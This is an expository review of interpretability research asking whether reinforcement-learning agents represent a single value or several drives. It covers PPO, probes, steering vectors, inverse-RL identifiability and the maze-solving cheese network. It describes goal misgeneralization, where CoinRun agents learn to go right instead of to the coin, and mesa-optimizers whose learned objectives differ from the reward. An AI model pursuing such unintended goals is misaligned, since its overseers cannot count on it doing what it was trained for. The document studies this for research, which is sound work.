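# Do reinforcement-learning agents represent one value or several drives? The interpretability evidence

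## Rewards, values and the tools for looking inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In nearly all recent work the agent is a neural network, which uses many adjustable numbers (weights) to turn an input such as a screen image into an output such as a button press, computing many intermediate numbers (activations) along the way. Interpretability research examines the weights and activations to find out how a network produces its behaviour. Although the agent learns from a single number, it is an open question whether the trained network compares all its options on one internal scale (a unified value), contains several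 mechanisms that each push towards their own target (separate drives), or fits neither description.

### Reward, return and value

At each step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state. Often the agent receives only an observation, which is a view of the state such as the current screen. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, that researchers often assume the observation reveals the whole state and then use one symbol for both. The agent's policy, π(a|s), maps a state to a probability for each action.

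Good play usually means giving up reward now for more later, so the algorithms work with sums of rewards over time. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy.

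*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of CoinRun, a simple platform game, in which the coin gives a reward of 10, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.999. Suppose the agent stands at a fork where jumping leads to the coin after 100 more steps and walking leads to it after 500. The return for jumping is 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 9.05, and the return for walking is about 6.06. These returns are the Q values of the two actions. If the policy jumps nine times out of ten, V at the fork is 0.9 × 9.05 + 0.1 × 6.06, or about 8.75. An action's advantage is Q minus V, so jumping is 0.30 better than the policy's average and walking is 2.69 worse. The two actions have different values even though the reward at the fork is zero for both.

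### Actor and critic

Training does not supply the true V or Q, so most agents in this literature learn an estimate of V alongside the policy, an approach called actor-critic training. The network has two outputs, or heads. The policy head (the actor) gives the action probabilities, and the value head (the critic) gives the estimate of V.

A widely used version is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The agent plays for a fixed number of steps. For each step, the algorithm computes δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state), which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic had estimated. A weighted sum of this δ and the later ones gives an estimate of the action's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive estimate and lowers the probability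 of the others. A clipping rule removes any gain in the training objective from changing a probability by more than a set proportion in one round (20 per cent in the paper's best-performing setting). The critic is trained at the same time to reduce the squared error between its estimates and the returns.

At the fork in CoinRun, an accurate critic gives the jump a δ of about +0.30. The jump has earned no reward yet, but it becomes more likely only because the critic assigns a high value to the next state. A critic with bad estimates would push the policy toward bad actions in the same way.

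IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) spreads training over many machines. Copies of the policy play in parallel and send records of their games to a central learner. By the time the learner processes a record, its own policy has changed, so a correction called V-trace reweights each step by how likely the current policy would have been to take the same action, up to a cap. The policy update still uses the reward plus a discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the critic's estimate for the current one.

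The two heads usually share one network body, especially in agents that work from images (*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO and placed both heads on a shared image-processing network adapted from the one in IMPALA. Sharing is optional, and Schulman and colleagues kept the two networks separate in their simulated-robot experiments. A shared body lets what the network learns for one output help the other, but it must also serve objectives whose gradients (the adjustments each would make to the weights) can differ in size and direction. Sharing matters for interpretability because training the critic puts information about value into a body that the policy also uses.

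When the agent acts, though, the program samples an action from the policy head's probabilities and ignores the value head, or critic. An engineer could delete the value head after training without changing the agent's behavior. So the presence of a value head in a PPO or IMPALA agent is no evidence that the agent chooses by comparing values. Langosco and colleagues also found a CoinRun agent whose critic and actor had learned different targets.

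DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, uses its value head when choosing moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives one number v, the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, a long series of simulated continuations. At each point in a simulation, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability from the network, and that have led to positions with high v. It then chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each candidate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) also notes that the search uses both heads. In chess, the search evaluated about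 80,000 positions a second, so the value head is in constant use at run time. If somebody switches the search off and plays the policy head's most probable move, the value head no longer affects the decision.

An agent trained by Q-learning estimates Q for every action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so its value estimates determine its policy.

### Why one reward does not settle the internal design

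A network trained on a single reward number need not represent value as a single number, because the reward affects the network only through the weight updates. The CoinRun agents receive pixels as input, not the reward. Training leaves a set of weights that produced high-reward behaviour on the training levels, and many different sets of weights could have done that.

Experiments in the game CoinRun show that training rewards can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. On those levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards, so the reward could not favour either goal. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin at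 random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

More data of that kind can establish how an agent behaves, but it reveals less about the mechanism, because two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour. In one network that draws a symmetrical skull, the symmetry is visible in the internal representations, and changing a weight alters the drawing in an orderly way. Networks that learned to draw the same skull by conventional gradient training usually ended up with two uncorrelated but entangled pathways, one for each side of the face. These networks are not reinforcement-learning agents, so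 the result doesn't show how a maze-runner or a chess network is built. It does show that even a complete record of a network's behaviour is not enough to infer its internal design.

### Channels and the residual stream

Agents that take images as input mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. These numbers are the filter's activations, and they record how strongly it responded at each position. Because the grid keeps the layout of the image, a researcher can display a channel as a picture and see, for instance, that it lights up wherever there is a wall.

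*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network whose channels match the input image unusually neatly. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The image has one pixel for each square of the 10 × 10 board, and each channel is also 10 × 10. Each of the network's three main layers carries two sets of 32 channels from one step to the next, so every square has 192 numbers attached to it.

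In many deeper networks, including the transformers behind language models, each layer adds its output to its input, and the running total is called the residual stream. A transformer keeps this total as a separate list of numbers for each word-piece of a text or, in some chess networks, for each square of the board. The residual stream is a natural place to measure or edit because everything one layer passes to a later one travels through it.

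### The tools

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the 192 activations at each square of the Sokoban board to predict which direction the agent would go when it next left that square, or whether it would never visit the square.

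In ablation, the researcher sets the output of a channel or layer to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the agent can no longer do. If a CoinRun agent with one channel set to zero still jumped over gaps but ran into every buzzsaw, that channel would probably matter for detecting buzzsaws. But the channel may never be zero in normal play, so performance can collapse only because the edit broke the network. Using the average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

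Activation patching, or resampling, replaces some of a network's activations with those it produced on another input. For example, a researcher can run the network on two CoinRun screens that differ only in where the coin is, then rerun it on the first screen with one channel's activations copied from the second run. If the action probabilities shift towards those of the second screen, the channel carries information about the coin's position that affects the choice.

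A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that the researcher adds or subtracts while the network runs. A common recipe takes the average activations on inputs with some property and subtracts the average on inputs without it. Taufeeque and colleagues used the probe's own direction p. Their edit replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p),

which is the smallest change that lifts the probe's score h·p to a chosen level α. If the score for "up" at some square is 4 and α is 10, the edit adds just enough of p to raise it by 6; if the score is already above 10 it does nothing. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The test is then whether the agent goes up.

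A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct the agent's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using more than a few at a time. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate each direction. In a CoinRun agent, one direction might respond only near the end wall and another only to enemies. A long list of separate features is poor evidence for separate drives, because the method splits activations into many parts by design, and how finely it splits them depends on the dictionary size and the penalty strength.

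### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. The clearest numbers come from Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues scored their probes by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. They then used the edit above to count how often changing a probe's reading changed the agent's action to match. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits along it worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases on average. The probe for the direction in which boxes would move scored 86.4, and its edits worked in 49.3 per cent. Only the box directions have much effect on what the agent does, although decoding alone would suggest that both are parts of a plan.

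A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use, which is a particular problem in the search for values. When the actor and critic share layers, those layers have to supply whatever the critic needs to estimate V, so a probe for value will probably succeed whether or not the policy uses that information. A more informative experiment is to change the value signal and see whether the agent's actions change.

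A failed edit also doesn't prove that the network ignores the edited information, because the same information may be stored elsewhere and the researcher may have changed only one copy. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the square where the box or agent currently stood, and they suspect that contradictory information at the other squares caused some of the network's odd responses. Strong edits (a high α) could also make the agent move randomly.

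## What would tell one value apart from several drives

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning produces inside a network, and their proposals don't correspond exactly to one value or several drives. Some expect the network to search for actions that score well on an internal objective. Others expect a collection of influences that become active in different situations. A network could also play well by following rules of thumb, without evaluating anything.

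### What training might produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. Programmers set the reward but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right although only the coin earned a reward.

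Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its mechanism, as a system that searches through options using an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. To show that a network is one, researchers have to find the search and the objective inside it, and some say they have done so in a network that plays Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but they add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

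*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest example in the paper is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model to predict the next state and another to predict reward. PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences and gives each a single score, its total predicted reward. Ngo and colleagues also intend the definition to cover an ordinary policy network that does something similar implicitly. They call it an open question how far existing networks do this, and expect it to become more common because planning uses limited data efficiently. Their definition allows one policy to have several goals, which may interact like conflicting drives in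 a person, so an agent could have goals in this sense without having a unified value.

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, decisions are shaped by several influences, called shards, each active in some contexts and inactive in others. Training creates shards by strengthening the computations that led up to a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner were writing about people, but supporters also apply the theory to artificial agents. These supporters expect a trained agent to be drawn to various things that used to precede reward,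 without having a general aim of getting reward.

Shard theory is too vague to answer this question. At the end of 2022 it had no exact definition of a shard and no specific account of how active shards combine to produce an action. If their outputs add up, the agent compares its options on one scale, but if one shard takes control and the others have no effect, the agent may not use a single scale. Some supporters also expect shards to settle eventually into something close to a single utility function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each a number. A contributor to the forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well but doesn't rule out later ones that maximize some goal.

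Alternatively, the policy may not evaluate anything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of plants, which run heuristics that evolution selected because they work, without trying to achieve anything. A CoinRun agent could similarly jump whenever a gap is near and otherwise move right. It would collect plenty of coins on the training levels without any internal estimate of how good a coin is. Such rules need less computation than predicting outcomes. They should also fail in new situations that an agent with a planner could handle, which makes the idea partly testable.

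### Why any policy can look like a maximizer

One approach is to watch the agent's choices and work backwards to the reward it seems to be maximizing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how little the choices reveal. They consider an agent that maximizes its return plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the policy (a measure of its randomness) multiplied by a constant τ, the temperature. The best policy for this agent gives each action the probability

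π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b and the Q values count the future bonuses along with the rewards. This formula is the softmax. The value of the state, V(s), equals τ times the logarithm of the sum, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ.

The right-hand side is the action's advantage divided by the temperature. An agent of this kind therefore reveals its advantages through its action probabilities.

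But the equation can also describe any other agent whose policy gives every action some probability, however the agent works inside. For any choice of V, defining Q(s, a) as V(s) + τ log π(a|s) gives a Q that would produce exactly that policy. Suppose an agent at a junction goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, and τ is 1. If V is 0, the Q values are −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. If V is 5, they are 4.78 and 3.39. Both pairs reproduce the behaviour exactly, because only the difference between the two Q values, 1.39, affects the choice.

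Cao and colleagues prove that a matching reward always exists too. For each choice of V there is exactly one:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, three per square, because the four probabilities in each square must sum to 1. The other 100 numbers are free, one value for each square. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same family of rewards and uses a least-squares rule to select one. The selected reward is unique because of the rule, which is no evidence that the agent uses it.

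Setting V to 0 everywhere leaves r = τ log π, where π is the policy and τ is the temperature. This reward is highest for the actions the agent was already most likely to take. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A planner and a policy made entirely of heuristics both optimize some reward, so finding such a reward doesn't distinguish them.

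In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use the softmax identity as a reason to look for value-related neurons in language models, but they describe it as motivation rather than proof. They are right to be cautious, because a policy fixes the differences between the Q values in a state but does not determine V. A network can therefore output the right probabilities without computing V.

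We learn even less from an agent's choices if it always takes its best action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action comes first but not by how much. Most policy heads avoid this problem because they end in a softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. The softmax also means nearly every policy network has a common scale of sorts in its last layer, with one score per button. A unified value must also compare outcomes, such as reaching a gem and reaching a key, across many different screens.

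### What gives the claim content

The claim that an agent maximizes a reward becomes testable once there are limits on what that reward can be. One limit is to require that the reward be simple. A reward of ten for the coin and nothing for anything else fits on one line, while the reward τ log π takes as long to write down as the policy π itself. Another limit is to require that the reward depend only on the agent's state and not on its action. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this second restriction is enough to recover the reward.

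Consistency is a stricter limit because it requires the same reward to explain the agent's behavior after its circumstances change. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from an agent that acts optimally for it under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Suppose a researcher moves the walls of the 100-square maze and records the agent's policy again. The two policies together contain 600 independent numbers, and a single reward has only 400, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward.

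The trivial reward τ log π predicts behaviour poorly when the layout changes. It makes V zero at every square in any layout, so it predicts that the agent will repeat its old action probabilities even where a new wall blocks the way. A reward of 10 at the coin predicts a detour. Cao and colleagues relate this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so past patterns of behaviour are a poor basis for forecasts. Predicting behaviour in a changed world requires knowing the goals of the people or agents involved.

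A reward that passes all of these checks still only describes behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call it the behavioural objective and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its search. An agent trained on thousands of mazes might take the detour because it evaluated two routes or because it learned a rule for walls, and telling which requires examining the network's internals.

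### Adding and switching

Finding several parts inside an agent doesn't show that it has several drives. Suppose an agent plays a game with gems, coins and keys. One part of its network recognizes objects and contributes 4.5 points for a gem, 3 for a coin and 2 for a key. Another part measures distance and subtracts 0.25 points per square. A gem 10 squares away then scores 2.0, a coin 8 squares away scores 1.0, and a key 6 squares away scores 0.5. The agent chooses by these totals, so it has a unified value, even though a researcher could locate the two parts, disable them separately, and call them a desire for gems and a dislike of walking.

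The same is true if the weights change with the situation. Keys might count for more when a locked chest is on the screen, but at any moment the agent still ranks everything by a single total.

Separate drives need a switch, or gate, that gives control to one mechanism without weighing it against the others. A second agent could choose by object type when two objects are about equally far away, and by distance alone when the distances differ by four squares or more. No part of this agent sets how many squares of walking a gem is worth. Supporters of shard theory have described a maze-solving network in similar terms.

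Some gates that switch between drives still rely on a common scale. If the strongest drive always wins, something in the network must compare the drives' strengths on a shared scale. Finding a gate is therefore not enough to rule out a common scale without also knowing what controls the gate.

### A worked example

Adding and switching lead to different patterns of choice. Suppose an agent compares options on one scale, with logistic noise. It then chooses A over B with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))), where u is the score, which is the softmax with two options and a temperature of 1. The log-odds of this choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equal u(A) − u(B), so the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C.

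For the agent that adds, the gem beats the coin by 1.0, so it chooses the gem 73 per cent of the time. The coin beats the key by 0.5, so it chooses the coin over the key 62 per cent of the time. The gem must then beat the key by the sum of these differences, 1.5, so we can predict without observing the choice that the agent will choose the gem over the key 82 per cent of the time.

The agent that switches can match the first two figures exactly. The coin is only two squares nearer than the gem, and the key is only two squares nearer than the coin, so the agent chooses by type in both cases. But the key is four squares nearer than the gem, so the agent chooses between those two by distance. The table gives two versions of this agent, which differ in how often they go to the nearer object when choosing by distance.

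| Choice | Adds on one scale | Switches, nearer object 90% of the time | Switches, nearer object 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem over coin | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin over key | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gem over key | 82% | 10% | 60% |

The 90 per cent version usually picks the gem over the coin, the coin over the key, and the key over the gem. This violates transitivity, which requires an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C to usually pick A over C as well. The 40 per cent version satisfies transitivity because it usually picks the gem over the key, but it does so 22 percentage points less often than a single scale with logistic noise predicts.

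Transitivity is generally a weaker test than the log-odds test. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of majority choice. Only two of those patterns are circular, so an agent whose preference in each pair was set by a coin flip would pass three times out of four. An agent with a strict order of priority (gems first, then coins, then keys) would always pass, even if it had no representation of how much better one object is than another. The log-odds test is much harder to pass by accident. With ten options, a single scale has only nine adjustable differences to fit the choice frequencies of 45 pairs.

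An agent with a single scalar value can still fail the log-odds test, because the test also assumes a particular kind of noise. If the agent acts at random in a fifth of its games, it can't choose one object over another more than 90 per cent of the time, so two strong preferences won't add up to a stronger one. Noise may also be larger for some pairs than for others. The agent may also fail because the value of an object depends on what else is there. If the key lies on the way to the gem, for example, setting off for the gem collects both, and the agent may be scoring whole routes on one scale while the researcher is trying to score objects. If the agent always picks the gem, the log-odds are infinite and the researcher can test only the order of its preferences.

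### Four tests for an internal value

Behavioural tests are more useful when combined with a candidate signal inside the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tests for an evaluative representation by checking whether it predicts preferences, tracks changes in them and steers choice. The list below adapts those three criteria and adds one about a common scale.

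1. Does the code cover different kinds of option? A signal that rises near coins may simply detect coins. A value signal should also help to predict choices that involve gems, keys and dangers.

2. Does it track changes in evaluation? A key is worth less once every chest is open, although it looks the same. A signal for "key" should stay put and a signal for the key's value should fall. It isn't enough for a signal to be high in good situations and low in bad ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence for valence (states that are good or bad for their subject) in language models, calls that a very thin condition, because other kinds of internal state could meet it as well.

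3. Does it cause choice? If raising the signal for the coin doesn't make the agent go for the coin more often, the policy may not be using it. The value head of a PPO agent can estimate returns accurately and still fail this test.

4. Does it put the options on a common scale? In the agent that adds, raising the coin's score by 0.5 should change every choice that involves the coin by the same amount in log-odds. The coin would beat the key 73 per cent of the time instead of 62, and the gem would beat the coin 62 per cent of the time instead of 73. In the agent that switches, the same edit to the coin's type score should do nothing whenever distance is in control.

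## Editing activations in a maze-solving network

In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner, one of the two people who proposed shard theory, tried to find a trained agent's goals by editing its activations. The agent is a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The team concluded in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, and that changing one activation is often enough to redirect it. They had already described most of the experiments in a forum post with the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Readers of that post raised the main objection to the conclusion, that the edits may have changed where the network registers the cheese rather than how strongly the cheese attracts it.

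### The agent and its training

The mazes fit on a 25 × 25 grid, and the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (four moves and staying put).

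Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks with PPO. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The networks differed only in where the cheese could appear during training. For the first it was always in the top-right square, for the second it was somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 × 5 network, which found the cheese in almost every training maze, and tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

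Going right was enough to earn the full reward in CoinRun, but going to the top right was not enough in the 5 × 5 mazes, because the mouse still had to find the cheese within that region. Turner makes this point in the comments under the forum post. The 5 × 5 network therefore had to respond to the cheese as well as the location. The network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square never goes out of its way for cheese, because it could earn the reward just by going to that square.

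### When the mouse goes for the cheese

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran past it towards the top-right corner. To find out why, the team sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in its old 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

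A logistic regression on three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time in mazes not used to fit it. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line. The distance between cheese and corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

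A long path also gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn, because its moves are partly random. The mouse could therefore miss distant cheese more often without being any less attracted to it. To check, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, so path length affects the choice itself.

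The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is more surprising, because an agent that discounts future reward should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not how close it looks on the screen. Turner had predicted from shard theory that straight-line distance would matter even after controlling for path length, and in the main regression it did.

This is the weakest of the three effects. Path length and straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three networks and slightly positive in a fourth. The weights on path length and on the distance between cheese and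 corner were negative in all 13.

In some mazes the mouse stops well short of the corner without having gone to the cheese. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so they first treated these cases as exceptions. They later called that a mistake and wrote that the agent's goals are "richer than" those two. In 2024 another researcher tested the network in a maze with no walls and no cheese. The mouse headed for the top-right corner when it was near an edge but had no clear preference in the middle. This suggests that "go to the top-right corner" only roughly describes what the network learned, although the maze was very unlike anything in training.

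### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. By moving the cheese around, the team found 11 channels in which a patch of positive activations moved with it. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to seek cheese and had no other visible effect.

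The team then resampled the 11 channels, replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if the walls differ. Those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, resampling from a different cheese position changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of them, against 11 per cent for the same position. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else, because resampling from the same position still sometimes changed the action.

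The result was weaker when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. For the 11 cheese channels, the average change was 1.26 per cent when the cheese position was random and 0.88 per cent when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Turner had expected a bigger contrast. The average may hide some of the effect because it counts every square equally, so many small changes can obscure a few important ones.

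### Moving the target

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false position into the channel should send the mouse there instead. The team set one activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

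To measure how well this works, the team used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities along the shortest path to the target:

P = (π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_t|s_t))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. The root makes short and long paths comparable. The team's announcement of the paper (2023) describes it as a rough measure of how likely a policy is to visit a given part of the maze. The team removed the cheese, targeted every reachable square in turn and averaged the results. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

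If the mouse took the right action with probability 0.647 at each of 20 steps, it would go straight to the target about once in 6,000 attempts, so a score of 0.647 doesn't mean that it gets there 65 per cent of the time. At 0.695 it would go straight there about once in 1,450 attempts, and even at 0.9 it would do so only 12 per cent of the time. The averages combine squares that are easy to target with squares that are very hard, so they are a poor guide to the success rate for any one square.

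Squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner were the easiest to target. The edits raised the path probability at every distance from the corner path, but it was lower for distant squares both before and after editing. Turner guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left 50 per cent of the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

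Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the mouse with vectors that cover all 128 channels. To make the cheese vector, they ran the network twice with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then changed the activations h at every later position of the mouse to

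h′ = h + α × (h with cheese at the start − h without cheese at the start).

Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. When the mouse is on the starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the edit is trivial. On other squares, the mouse's position has changed the activations, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to match those for a maze without cheese.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector (α = +1) made no difference. Random numbers of a similar size made the policy partly incoherent, so the effect of subtraction isn't just general damage.

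Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, describes a second vector, based on the team's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a path leads to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner opened such a path in a maze, recorded the activations, and subtracted the original maze's activations. Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner did not know why.

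| Edit | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost no change |

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the cheese vector could signal that there is nothing at that spot. Adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there, adding little to what the network has already registered. The top-right vector may work in a similar way. Adding it could signal an open path to the extreme corner, while subtracting it in a maze with no such path would remove a signal that isn't there. On this account, both vectors change what the network registers about the maze. If they instead changed how much the mouse values something, they should normally work in both directions, unless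 that value was already at its maximum or minimum.

When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team was surprised that the two edits did not interfere with each other. The network may have two separate drives, but an agent that weighs everything on one scale would behave the same way, because lowering the cheese's score and raising the corner's would both favor the corner.

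The cheese vector worked on the 5 × 5 network and on nearly all of the other 14. Before trying it on those 14, Turner gave an 80 per cent chance that it would work on at least seven. The exceptions were the network that never goes out of its way for cheese and, less clearly, the 2 × 2 network, which rarely does.

### Wanting the cheese or knowing where it is

A reader of the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could be the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's information about its location, but not necessarily its desire for cheese. Similarly, a person who goes to the wrong shop because of a false address still wants the same things.

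Several results support the view that the cheese vector carries information about where the cheese is, rather than setting the strength of the mouse's drive toward it. Subtracting the vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector made in one maze also worked in others, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that weakened the drive toward cheese should work wherever the cheese is. When the team gave the network a false cheese location by resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse usually ignored that location and headed for the corner, as it often does when real cheese is that far away.

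In a few mazes, however, the mouse behaved differently after the subtraction than it did with no cheese present, so hiding the cheese doesn't fully explain the effect. Mini and colleagues call that explanation an important approximation. The remaining effect need not involve desire. The team computed the vector at the starting square and used it everywhere else, so the edit may have hidden the cheese imperfectly.

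The team gave two replies to the reader's question. One was that channels 42, 55 and 88 all track the cheese but seem to start cheese-seeking computations under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 55 or 88 gave similar results, while editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze. It would be odd for the later layers to treat the channels differently if they only recorded the cheese's position. But the channels could also be redundant copies of that position which the later layers use in different ways, for reasons unrelated to how much the mouse values cheese.

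Turner replied that he uses "motivation" for any part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese when there is cheese. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so by his definition editing it edits the motivation. He added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation. That is a fair point, but his definition is too broad to separate one value from several drives. It would also include the yellow pixels in the input image, because erasing them stops the mouse from going to the cheese. Another commenter used the same comparison to argue that the mouse had simply stopped seeing the cheese.

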